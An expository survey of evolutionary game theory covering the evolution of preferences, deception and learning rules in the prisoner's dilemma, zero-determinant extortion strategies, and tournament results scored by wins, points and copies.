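Schaffer's two-firm market, where the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, gives a simple example. Suppose some owners want only profit, while others also enjoy selling and value each unit sold at 3 on top of the profit. Each owner knows what the other wants and chooses the output that is best for her given the other's output.

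If the rival produces y, a profit-seeker's best output is (12 − y)/2 and a sales-lover's is (15 − y)/2. Two profit-seekers therefore produce 4 each. When a sales-lover meets a profit-seeker, they produce 6 and 3, and the price is 3. Two sales-lovers produce 5 each, and the price is 2. The resulting profits are:

| Profit | Against a profit-seeker | Against a sales-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | 16 | 9 |
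| Sales-lover | 18 | 10 |

If profit alone determines how common each kind of owner becomes, sales-lovers take over from any starting share under the replicator equation. They care less about profit than profit-seekers do, but they earn more of it against either kind of rival. As they spread, everyone's profit falls from 16 to 10.

Producing 6 would earn the sales-lover only 12 if her rival stayed at 4. She earns 18 because her rival knows that she will produce a lot whatever happens, and cuts his own output to 3. Her rival would not believe a profit-seeker who announced that she would produce 6, since she would rather produce 4.5 once he had cut back.

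Any bonus below 6 per unit earns more than 16 against a profit-seeker, and a bonus of 3 earns the most. Similarly, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's true payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player.

### When players can see what others want

Under the same approach, cooperation can also spread in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose some players are materialists, who want only points, and others are reciprocators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3 but value every other outcome at its points. A reciprocator prefers to cooperate if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

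If players can see each other's preferences, reciprocators defect against materialists and can cooperate with one another. They earn 3 against each other and 1 against materialists, who earn 1 against everybody. Reciprocators therefore spread from any starting share, even though each could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting when another reciprocator cooperates.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved that when preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient. The reason is an argument from Arthur Robson's 1990 work, which he called the secret handshake. If a population plays inefficiently, mutants can behave like the residents when they meet residents, and do better when they meet each other. In the market, for example, mutants could produce 5 against sales-lovers, earning 10, and 3 against each other, earning 18. The population of sales-lovers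 is therefore stable only if no such mutant can arise.

Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient. Suppose a mutant in a population of reciprocators is indifferent between the two moves and defects 40 per cent of the time. A reciprocator can see this and still prefers to cooperate, so the mutant averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points and spreads. In Heller and Mohlin's proof that cooperation can be stable, the resident is less tolerant. She is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if her partner is certain to cooperate, but strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that her partner will defect, so no mutant can earn more than 3 points from her.

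A stable population can still accumulate mutants that do equally well, and these can leave it open to invasion by other mutants, as happens with tit for tat. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games*, found that the more kinds of mutant a population must resist, the more efficient its play must be.

### When preferences are hidden

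If players cannot see each other's preferences, reciprocators have to treat every partner alike. When a share x of the population are reciprocators and they cooperate, they average 3x points while materialists average 1 + 4x, so the reciprocators' share falls. Once it reaches one-half, cooperating is no longer worthwhile even for reciprocators, and everybody defects. All players then earn 1, so selection stops, even though nearly half the population may still value mutual cooperation at 6.

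Selection on hidden preferences thus constrains what people do more than what they want. In a 2015 draft of their article, Heller and Mohlin credit Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, among others, with showing in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, stable preferences must lead to a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Dekel and his colleagues confirmed this and added that every strict equilibrium is stable, including an inefficient one such as mutual defection.

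Intermediate cases are less settled. Suppose that each player recognises her partner's type with probability p, and consider mutants in a population of materialists who cooperate only when they recognise one of their own. They earn 1 from the residents, but from each other they average

1 + 3p − p²

which is 1.29 when p is 0.1. Mutual defection is therefore unstable for any p above zero. Heller and Mohlin showed that cooperation isn't stable either unless p is exactly 1, so the prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome for any value in between. One difficulty is that tolerant residents let mutants defect some of the time, while intolerant residents defect against every partner they fail to recognise as soon as a few defectors are about.

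Preferences can matter even when they are hidden, if people are more likely to meet their own type. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull derived the preference that selection favours in this case, and called its bearer *Homo moralis*. She maximises

(1 − k) × her payoff given what her partner does + k × her payoff if her partner did the same as she does

and the stable value of k equals r, the probability that a rare mutant meets another of her type. Take the earlier example in which r is 0.4, and let y be the probability that her partner cooperates. Her utility is 1.2 + 1.8y from cooperating and 1 + 2.4y from defecting, so she cooperates only if y is less than one-third. A population of such players settles at cooperating one-third of the time, the same as the share of cooperators in the example.

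Her two utilities are the fitness formulas for cooperators and defectors in that example. But she can consider only what her choice causes, because the correlation is already part of her preferences. Jeffrey's theory would instead require her to treat her choice as evidence about her partner.

Assortment can also result from players' own choices. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* studies populations in which preferences are visible and determine both whom people choose as partners and how they play. Neither selfish preferences nor a preference for efficiency is sure to prevail. Selfish players can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium and do worse than others.

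### Players who can fake their preferences

Being visibly willing to cooperate is valuable, so selection should favour players who can fake that willingness. Heller and Mohlin let deception evolve together with preferences. Each individual in their model inherits a preference and a level of cunning, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two players differ in cunning, the more cunning one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver then sees the other player's preferences and can make that player expect any move. If nobody is deceived, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

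In nearly all games, the only stable populations play efficiently in every match and have the lowest level of cunning. Whether such a population exists depends on the gain from departing from efficient play, which in the standard prisoner's dilemma is 5 − 3 = 2 points. Cooperation is stable if, for every level of cunning,

cost of that level / chance of deceiving the least cunning ≥ 2

If a cunning player succeeds half the time, for instance, cooperation is stable only if her cunning lowers her score by at least 1 point. If it lowers her score by 0.8, she averages 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 = 3.2 in a population of naive cooperators, who average 3, so cooperation is unstable. No other outcome is stable either. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle between naive cooperation and a mixture of more and less cunning players.

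Cunning can also use up everything it wins. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win gives 1 and a loss −1, and cunning players have 1 deducted from their payoff in return for the ability to beat every naive opponent. A population with 10 per cent naive players can be stable. The cunning players beat the naive ones but mostly meet each other and draw, so they average −0.9 after the deduction. The naive players lose nine times out of ten and also average −0.9. Everybody would average zero if nobody could deceive.

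Heller and Mohlin deliberately made deception very powerful to show that stable play must be efficient even then. The result depends more on the assumption that equally cunning players can see each other's preferences. When their 2015 draft assumes that such players can't, any strict equilibrium can be stable, however inefficient.

### What learners find rewarding

All these models assume that players reach an equilibrium quickly, given what they want. In *Learning to cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2016) also modelled how players learn. Each individual inherits four inner rewards, one for each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, and any of them can be negative. She is paired with one partner for life and learns by trial and error from these rewards, but her number of offspring depends only on the material payoffs.

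The learner adds each reward to a running total for the move she has just made, and usually chooses the move with the higher total. A move she uses often can therefore build up its total faster than one that gives a larger reward each time. A pair can settle on an outcome only if both players find it rewarding.

Dridi and Akçay first compared a few fixed types. Selfish learners find only their own defection rewarding, and learn to defect against everyone. "Realistic" learners have rewards with the same sign as their material payoffs. They learn to defect against selfish learners but sometimes learn to cooperate with each other, so they can invade a selfish population. A learner whose inner rewards equal her material payoffs counts as realistic, so she can do better than the selfish type without caring about her partner.

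All four rewards then evolved freely in simulations with 2,000 individuals and matches of 150 rounds. The most successful learners usually found mutual cooperation rewarding and disliked cooperating with a defector. Selfish learners also did well, and made up the population about 15 to 20 per cent of the time whatever the benefit of cooperation. When matches lasted only 10 rounds, selfish learners became the most common type. They quickly learned to defect, while the conditional cooperators did not have time to learn to defect against them.

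In another set of simulations, each learner's rewards depended on her partner's payoff as well as her own. When cooperation was valuable enough, learners evolved to value their partners' success. This did not necessarily produce more mutual cooperation, because many of these learners found every outcome rewarding, including being exploited. Pairs often settled into one partner cooperating while the other defected.

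### Selfish learners and fair-minded learners

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) put two learning rules in competition. Each strategy again consists of five probabilities of cooperating, and a learner occasionally considers a small random change to one of them. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises her own average score against her current partner.

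The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals. Sometimes the learner accepts a change only if it raises the pair's total score, and sometimes only if it narrows the gap between the two scores. The probability that she goes by the total is

e^(−gap²/2s²)

where s is her tolerance of inequality. With the value used for the main example, s = 0.1, she always goes by the total when the scores are equal, does so 61 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1, and hardly ever when it is 0.3.

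In that example, a player who cooperates loses 1 and her partner gains 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Pairs of selfish learners with random starting strategies mostly ended up defecting, and only about 6 per cent reached mutual cooperation. When just one of the two was a fair-minded learner, most pairs cooperated. Such pairs escaped defection even when both players started by always defecting, whereas two selfish learners never escaped from that start.

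The pair can escape mutual defection because a fair-minded learner will accept a loss that a selfish one won't. When both defect, their scores are equal, so she tries to raise their combined score and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers her score below her partner's, which makes her favour changes to her strategy that reward him only for cooperating. In a long match, cooperating raises the partner's own score once it increases the chance that she cooperates in the next round by more than one-half, because he then gives up 1 point and gains more than 1 on average. From that point, a selfish partner learns to cooperate.

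Both goals are necessary. A learner who cared only about the total score ended up cooperating unconditionally while her selfish partner defected. One who cared only about equality got equal but low scores.

McAvoy and colleagues then had selfish and fair-minded learning compete. They estimated each rule's average score against itself and against the other after a given number of opportunities to change strategy, and put the four averages into the replicator equation. With fewer than about 20 opportunities, selfish learning took over. With slightly more, the outcome depended on the rules' starting shares, and with more than about 60, fair-minded learning took over whatever its starting share.

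Selfish learners scored at least as much as their fair-minded partners in every game. They could still die out, because they did badly against each other and the replicator equation compares average scores over all partners. Tit for tat spreads among defectors for the same reason, although it scores 9 to the defector's 14 whenever the two meet.

When players had enough time to learn, fair-minded learning also took over in the other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including one where players do best by taking turns. Pairs that included a fair-minded learner usually discovered this. Fair-minded learning also took over in stag hunts, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a single round.

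Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish pairs already earned the highest possible total, even if they shared it unequally. In the battle of the sexes, for example, selfish learners often settled on one player always insisting and the other always giving way. Fair-minded learners took turns, which divided the total more evenly but gave the same average payoff, and the replicator equation depends only on that average.

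The case against selfish learning is therefore strong when only these two rules are compared, but the comparison somewhat favoured fair-minded learning. McAvoy and colleagues chose the fair-minded rule's tolerance of inequality separately for each game, usually to maximise its score against a selfish learner, though they report that a single value gave similar results. They also didn't test it against every other rule, so another rule might invade a population of fair-minded learners.

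### Do people learn selfishly?

To see whether selfish learning describes people, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with each point worth ten cents. The students were not told that their opponent was a computer program. Each program used a zero-determinant strategy, which fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores whatever the other player does.

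A "strongly extortionate" program limited how far the student's average score could rise above 1, the score for mutual defection, to a third of the program's own gain. If the student always cooperated, the student would average about 1.9 points per round and the program 3.7. If the student always defected, both would average 1. Against a "strongly generous" program, both would average 3 if the student always cooperated. If the student always defected, the student would average about 2.2 and the program 0.7.

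Full cooperation thus gave students their highest score against either program. It earned them about 0.9 points per round more than constant defection against the extortionate program and 0.8 more against the generous one. But it gave the student and the program equal scores only when the program was generous, so a student who disliked inequality had a reason to cooperate with the generous program and defect against the extortionate one.

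Sixteen students faced each of these two programs. Both groups cooperated 31 per cent of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, students cooperated 85 per cent of the time against the generous program but only 33 per cent against the extortionate one. Simulated selfish learners learned to cooperate with both, while fair-minded learners fully cooperated only with the generous program. With milder versions of the programs, the difference in students' cooperation was smaller and not statistically significant.

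This is good evidence against a model of selfish learning in which learners compare long-run averages, but weaker evidence that the students cared about fairness. The extortionate program never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who then tried cooperating lost a point at once and could only gain later. A student who learned from each round's result could easily have given up. Students who thought they were playing a person may also have defected to pressure that person into treating them better, which is a sensible way to pursue points. The difference disappeared when students knew that their opponent was a computer, but this fits both the fairness and the pressure explanations, since a program can't be persuaded or be unfair in the usual sense.

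### When careless learning pays

Learners also differ in how closely they follow their payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let this sensitivity evolve. From time to time, one of two players compares her payoff with what the other move would have earned, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−b × gain))

where b is her sensitivity. At zero she tosses a coin, and at very high values she always picks the better move. Over many such revisions she earns an average payoff, which determines how fast her level of sensitivity spreads.

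In most one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, more sensitive learners outcompete less sensitive ones. Sensitivity then keeps rising and everyone's payoff falls, because sensitive learners are better at discovering that defecting gives them a higher payoff.

The snowdrift game is different. In the example Couto and colleagues use, players get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. Both players would therefore rather defect while the other cooperates, but would cooperate if the other were sure to defect. Their formulas give the following averages for learners with a sensitivity of 2 and 16:

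| Average payoff | Against a noisy learner (2) | Against a sensitive learner (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy learner (2) | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sensitive learner (16) | 0.628 | 0.727 |

A noisy learner does slightly better than a sensitive one against a sensitive opponent. When the noisy player is cooperating and her opponent is defecting, she would lose only 0.1 by switching, and she does so 45 per cent of the time when she reconsiders. Both players are then defecting, and the sensitive one soon switches to cooperating. When the noisy player is the one defecting, she would lose 0.5 by switching and does so only 27 per cent of the time. She therefore leaves the worse role more often than the better one. In a population that started with no sensitivity, sensitivity rose to about 5.6 and stopped.

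In some stag hunts the population instead split into very sensitive learners and learners who chose almost at random. Couto and colleagues found this split only when defecting is the better choice against someone equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the standard points, the choice between tit for tat and constant defection is such a game if matches last between 2 and 2.5 rounds on average. In longer matches, tit for tat is the better choice against someone equally likely to use either strategy, so greater sensitivity helps both players to cooperate. Whether a learner choosing between these two strategies is better off noisy or sensitive may therefore depend on how long her matches last.

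### Should a rational player adopt what selection favours?

Someone who wants the material payoff might read these models as advice about what else to want or how to learn. The advice is sound for the owner in the market if her rival can see that she has taken it. Becoming a sales-lover would then raise her profit from 16 to 18, as would hiring a manager and publicly paying him a bonus of 3 per unit sold. If her rival couldn't see the change, he would keep producing 4 while she produced 5.5. Her profit would fall to 13.75, so in that case she should go on wanting only profit.

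Even if preferences are visible, a materialist has a reason to become a reciprocator only if she expects to meet people who are already reciprocators. If everyone else is a materialist, she will earn 1 from each of them, just as before. Reciprocators spread through a population because they meet each other, which is the E(J, J) term again. That term doesn't matter to a lone chooser, because changing her own preferences doesn't create another reciprocator for her to meet.

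A player who knows her opponent is a selfish learner should sometimes reject the rule that selection favours. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, fair-minded learning can bring her about 3 points a round. If she instead plays the strongly extortionate strategy and never changes it, a selfish learner will learn to cooperate and she will average 3.7. This strategy can't take over a population, because two extortioners defect against each other and get 1 each, while a selfish learner gets 1.9 against an extortioner. But that doesn't matter to a player who has only this one opponent and knows how he learns.

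Selection can also only favour types that are in the model. In the snowdrift game, being noisy raises a player's average payoff against a sensitive learner from 0.727 to 0.735. A rational player who understood the learner could defect every time. The learner would come to cooperate about 83 per cent of the time, and she would average 1.25. Some AI learners try to gain by shaping how their opponents learn in this way. But if both players keep defecting, they both get nothing.

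## Simulations and tournaments: the same strategies scored by wins, points and copies

A player who exploits a learner outscores him, but whether she has done well depends on the measure, which can be the number of opponents she outscores, her total points, or the number of copies of her strategy some generations later. Researchers have run tournaments and simulations using each measure, and a strategy near the top by one can be near the bottom by another.

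### Axelrod's tournament and a forum contest

In 1980 Robert Axelrod invited scientists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, and tit for tat collected the most points. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), the tournament had only 14 strategies, and Axelrod had shared preliminary results with the entrants, which may have influenced what they submitted. Tit for tat also won a follow-up in which he scored strategies by copies, so that each one's share of the next generation depended on its points.

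Tit for tat would have done badly on wins, because the best it can do in a match is draw. It defects only after its opponent has, so whenever it gets 5 points for defecting alone, its opponent has already got 5 the same way.

In 2011 a member of the forum LessWrong organised a contest that scored the same entries by points and by copies. Matches lasted exactly 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 0. Readers sent in 21 different strategies, and the organiser added one that moved at random.

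The winner on points was a version of tit for tat that defected in the last two rounds and permanently stopped cooperating with opponents who defected too much. Two entries won every match except their draw with each other, but took the last two places on points. One was constant defection, which four people had submitted, and the other opened with five defections so that it could recognise copies of itself.

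For the second contest, the organiser started with 90 copies of each strategy, paired them at random, and used their points to set the number of copies in the next generation. Both unbeaten strategies were extinct by generation six. After 100 generations, the winner on points also had the most copies.

Points and copies can still come apart if the simulation runs for longer. The organiser added 11 strategies from readers of his blog and let the enlarged field evolve for more than a thousand generations. By generation 600 only three strategies remained. They all cooperated with one another until near the end, but two of them defected in the last two rounds and the third defected in the last three. The totals follow from the payoffs:

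| Total over 100 rounds | Against a two-round defector | Against a three-round defector |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the last two rounds | 394 | 390 |
| Defects in the last three rounds | 397 | 391 |

The three-round defector scores more against either kind. It was the rarest of the three at generation 600, with 374 copies, but after generation 1,000 it had 1,374 and the other two had 625 between them. Unlike a tournament score, which depends on every entrant, the number of copies eventually depends on how a strategy does against the other survivors. Here the survivors were moving along the path that backward induction predicts, and a complete takeover would have lowered everyone's total from 394 to 391.

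### Controlling the other player's score

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, claimed that one player could do much better than these tournaments suggested. William Press was a computer scientist and Freeman Dyson a physicist. They introduced zero-determinant strategies, like those that the 60 students faced, and showed that some of them can even fix the opponent's average score in an endless match. The name comes from their proof, which works by making a determinant equal zero. (From here on, scores are averages per round rather than totals.)

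Such a player needs to remember only the last round. Her strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only she did, after only he did, and after neither did. Press and Dyson's example of an extortioner is

(11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0)

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof without determinants, and for this extortioner it takes only a few lines. Let a, b, c and d be the long-run shares of rounds with the four outcomes, in the same order. Over a long match she cooperates as often in one round as in the next, so

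a + b = (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c

which simplifies to 4a + 13b = 7c. Her average score exceeds 1 by 2a − b + 4c, and his exceeds 1 by 2a + 4b − c. If we subtract three times his excess from hers, we get −4a − 13b + 7c, which is zero. Therefore

her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1)

If he always cooperates, b and d are zero, a is 7/11 and c is 4/11. She then scores exactly 41/11 (about 3.73) and he scores 21/11 (about 1.91), as mentioned earlier. If he always defects, they both get 1.

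Even a constant defector has a reason to try cooperating with her once. He loses a point in that round, because she always defects after mutual defection. But she then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and if he has gone back to defecting, she continues to cooperate with probability 1/2 each round. He can therefore expect 7/13 of a round in which he gets 5 points instead of 1, a gain of 28/13, or about 2.2 points, for the one he lost.

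In Press and Dyson's numerical tests, an opponent who made small changes that raised his own score always ended up cooperating fully, even with an extortioner whose gain over mutual defection was five times his. He then averaged 1.59 points per round, and the extortioner averaged 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that every such path leads to full cooperation, but they thought it likely for the standard payoffs.

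Press and Dyson called this opponent an "evolutionary" player, loosely defined as somebody who adjusts his strategy to maximise his own score without considering his opponent's score or strategy. They contrasted him with a player who has a theory of mind, who thinks his opponent might change her strategy in response to his. Such a player might refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. The match then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, gone to lunch, he only loses points by refusing.

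### What extortioners earn from their own kind

When two of these extortioners meet, each gets only 1, because each one's surplus over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. This begins to matter when extortion spreads through a population.

Suppose a population contains only extortioners and unconditional cooperators. Against a cooperator, an extortioner gets 41/11 where another cooperator would get 3, a lead of 8/11. Against an extortioner, a cooperator gets 21/11 where another extortioner would get 1, a lead of 10/11. With a share x of extortioners, the two types do equally well when

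(1 − x) × 8/11 = x × 10/11

which gives x = 4/9. Under the replicator equation the population settles there from any mixed start, and everybody averages about 2.5. Extortioners win every match against cooperators and yet can't replace them. The resting point isn't safe from other strategies either. A constant defector would average 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 5, or about 3.2, in this population, and so would spread.

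In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) examined the other kind of control, where a player fixes her opponent's score. Their main example, which we can call the score-setter, has the probabilities (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and holds every opponent to an average of 2. Against Pavlov, which cooperates after both players made the same move, it averages 27/11, or about 2.45, so it wins every long match. (This fraction is upside down in the preprint's main text but correct in the methods section.) But two score-setters get only 2 each when they play each other, whereas two Pavlov players get 3 each by cooperating.

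| Average per round | Against the score-setter | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Score-setter | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

If a share x of the population plays Pavlov, Pavlov is ahead by 6x/11, so it takes over from any starting share. It doesn't need to beat the score-setter, because both types score 2 against score-setters and their scores differ only in matches against Pavlov.

Adami and Hintze checked this in simulations with 1,024 agents. In each time step, every agent made one move against each of eight random opponents. The program then replaced 0.1 per cent of the agents, so an agent faced the same opponent for about 500 moves on average. It chose the new agents' parents in proportion to their payoffs. The score-setter started at 40 or 60 per cent of the population. Averaged over 40 runs, the strategies' shares followed much the same course as in the replicator equation, and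 Pavlov drove the score-setter out.

A score-setter can do better against other strategies. It averages about 3.67 against unconditional cooperators, who get 3 from each other, so it replaces them and lowers the population's average score from 3 to 2. It also has a tiny advantage over a forgiving strategy that Adami and Hintze called the general cooperator. It earns 2.125 against general cooperators, who earn 2.11 against each other. Yet when Adami and Hintze let mutations change the strategies' probabilities, populations that began with the score-setter evolved into general cooperators. The score-setter's control depends on an exact relation between its four probabilities, and most mutations break it.

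### Recognising copies

The score-setter's main weakness is its poor score against its own kind, which it could overcome by recognising copies of itself and cooperating with them. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, constant defectors get 2 from the score-setter and 1 from each other. The score-setter gets 0.75 from defectors, so without recognition it loses to them. With recognition it gets 3 from its own kind, and it takes over once it makes up more than 20 per cent of the population. If defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Adami and Hintze expected a succession of such countermeasures, including mutants that imitate the signal used for recognition.

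This partly answers Press and Dyson's surprising proof that a player who remembers more than the last round gains no advantage from it against an opponent who remembers only that round. The proof concerns the scores in that match. A longer memory can still help a strategy in a population, because two players who use the strategy may recognise each other and change how they play.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, found that programs can learn through training to recognize their own kind, without anyone designing them to. They trained three programs, each to take over a population that began as half copies of the program and half copies of an opposing strategy. Two of the three evolved a "handshake", a series of opening moves used as a signal. One of these cooperates on its first move and defects on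 its second. After that it cooperates with its own kind, but it defects against nearly every strategy that doesn't open in a compatible way.

Other programs, trained to maximise their points against many different opponents, generally didn't defect first and had no handshake. In populations of 14, a single copy of the best of them took over about 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. The handshake programs were worse at invading, but 13 of them could resist a single newcomer more than 99 per cent of the time, which was better than the other programs managed. Knight and his colleagues also trained a program to maximise its margin over its opponent, and got something close to grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects.

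The goal of training therefore affected both which strategy evolved and which one won. A handshake loses points against strangers and regains them only against copies, so it suits a program that starts with half the population. The LessWrong entry that opened with five defections also recognised copies of itself, but it started with one twenty-second of the population and met too few of them to survive.

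### Losing the match and taking over

Extortion has a generous counterpart. An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain above 1, the mutual-defection score. A generous player accepts the larger share of any loss below 3, the score for mutual cooperation. For example, a player with the probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) always satisfies

her score − 3 = 2 × (her opponent's score − 3)

If both players cooperate throughout, both sides of the equation are zero. Otherwise, she falls short of the full-cooperation score by twice as much as her opponent does, so she can draw a match but never win one.

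Combining this equation with the extortioner's gives the score for a match between the two. The generous player averages 1.4 and the extortioner 2.2.

| Average per round | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 3 | 1.4 |
| Extortioner | 2.2 | 1 |

The extortioner wins the only match in the table that does not end in a tie. But the generous player's score is higher in both columns, so she takes over a large population from any starting share. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reported that against human opponents, too, extortioners won their matches but earned less than generous players.

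Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered an extortionate strategy and a generous one in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The extortionate strategy won many matches but scored few points. The generous strategy won few matches but, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Paper* noted, had the highest total, ahead of tit for tat. Another commenter there worked out that getting the most points from an extortioner over a long match meant cooperating nearly all the time and losing the match. In his view, such a player wasn't losing in any significant sense, because her goal was to score points.

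Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reran that tournament and then held one with 204 strategies. The reversal was at least as striking in the larger tournament.

| Strategy | Rank by points | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program trained for points | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
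| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Pavlov | 88 | 2.62 | 10% |
| Extortioner (three times the other's gain) | 202 | 1.81 | 86% |
| Constant defection | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The highest scorers exploited weaker opponents but cooperated with each other. The extortioner treated every opponent the same way and often ended up in mutual defection.

To score the field by copies, Knight and his colleagues removed the strategies that used the length of the match, gave the rest equal shares of the population, and applied the replicator equation. The two strategies that ended with the most copies had also scored the most points in the tournament. Some agreement was inevitable because, when all shares are equal, a strategy's average payoff in the population is practically its tournament score, so the high scorers grow first. The LessWrong simulation shows that the order can still change once the low scorers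 have gone.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked how generous a strategy can be without becoming vulnerable. They called a strategy robust if, when differences in payoff have only a weak effect on copying, no single newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N. For a generous zero-determinant strategy, this requires

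opponent's loss / own loss ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

where both losses are measured from the score for mutual cooperation. The right side is slightly more than 1/2 in a large population, so a generous player may lose almost twice as much as her opponent, but no more. The strategy in the example above loses exactly twice as much and narrowly fails the test. The newcomers that can exploit it are those that defect against it and cooperate with each other.

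Stewart and Plotkin also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, all extortioners at the start. When mutation could produce only zero-determinant strategies, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed any strategy based on the last round, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

### How many players it takes

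The generous player's lead over the extortioner holds in a large population. But in a population of two, the extortioner gets 2.2 and the generous player 1.4, so the extortioner is more likely to leave offspring. This is the spite that Schaffer described. The extortioner's equation gives the exact population size needed to avoid it.

Suppose a newcomer enters a population of extortioners and averages 1 + g against each of them. In that match the extortioner gets 1 + 3g. The newcomer plays only extortioners, but each extortioner plays the newcomer once and otherwise meets its own kind, for an average of 1 + 3g/(N − 1). If g is positive, the newcomer is ahead when

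N > 4

and the size of g doesn't matter. If an extortioner takes k times the other's gain, the population must have more than 1 + k members. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the same threshold for Pavlov against extortioners.

Knight and colleagues found a similar change in their 2017 simulations, which covered populations of 2 to 14. They point out that a takeover in a population of two depends on which strategy scores more when the two meet, so the ranking amounts to a count of wins. These rankings were almost no use for predicting results in larger populations. Constant defection came second out of 164 strategies in a population of two, but 101st when it had to invade a population of 14. An extortioner that took four times its opponent's gain fell from 16th to 145th.

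Hilbe and colleagues simulated a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some of her own payoff to give her partner a larger benefit. Selection favoured extortion in very small populations, but not in those with more than about ten members. Larger populations also had higher average payoffs, mainly because strategies resembling Pavlov became common.

Extortioners still helped start cooperation. A few Pavlov players do badly in a population of constant defectors, because they keep offering to cooperate. Extortioners get the same long-run score as the defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov does better than the extortioners. With the standard points, Pavlov gets 1.45 against an extortioner, while an extortioner gets only 1 against another extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues concluded that extortion can be a catalyst for cooperation but is not the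 long-run outcome of evolution, except in very small populations. Tit for tat can also be a catalyst, since its numbers can grow by chance among defectors too.

Extortion can last in a large population whose members play only against a separate population. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. Hosts compete with other hosts but play only symbionts, so an extortionate host never meets another extortioner, and the low scores extortioners would get against each other have no effect.

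If extortion has led the symbionts to cooperate unconditionally, however, a host does even better by defecting, which earns it 5 points instead of 3.73 under the standard scoring. Hosts that adapt quickly will therefore give up extortion, and the symbionts will then stop cooperating. In the simulations, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When symbionts evolved faster, the hosts came to use extortion and ended up with more than 90 per cent of the gains on average. They adapted too slowly to abandon a strategy that scored well over time.

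In Press and Dyson's original pair, the extortioner also keeps her strategy fixed while her opponent adapts, and neither ever plays a copy of themselves.

### The exchange on Edge

In June 2012 the website Edge published an exchange about the discovery under the title *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. The science writer William Poundstone took the result to show that cleverness and unfairness triumph after all. Press explained that he had made the discovery while searching by computer for evolutionarily stable strategies. His program kept crashing because it assumed that a player's strategy always affects her own score, which isn't true against a score-setter. Dyson then worked out the general equations in a day, but Press still didn't know the answer to his original question.

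Commenting on Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, Dyson noted that the generous strategy had a high score and few wins, while the extortionate one had a low score and many wins. He concluded that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution, and vice versa. He also wrote that he had known nothing about the prisoner's dilemma until Press taught him about it, and that he doubted its value as a model of how cooperation evolved.

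Dyson described the tournament correctly but drew the wrong inference about selection. His conclusion holds only if selection rewards winning matches, which it effectively does in a population of two. In a large population where points determine the number of offspring, the table for generous players and extortioners shows the opposite, because a generous player who loses a match to an extortioner can still have more points than the average extortioner.

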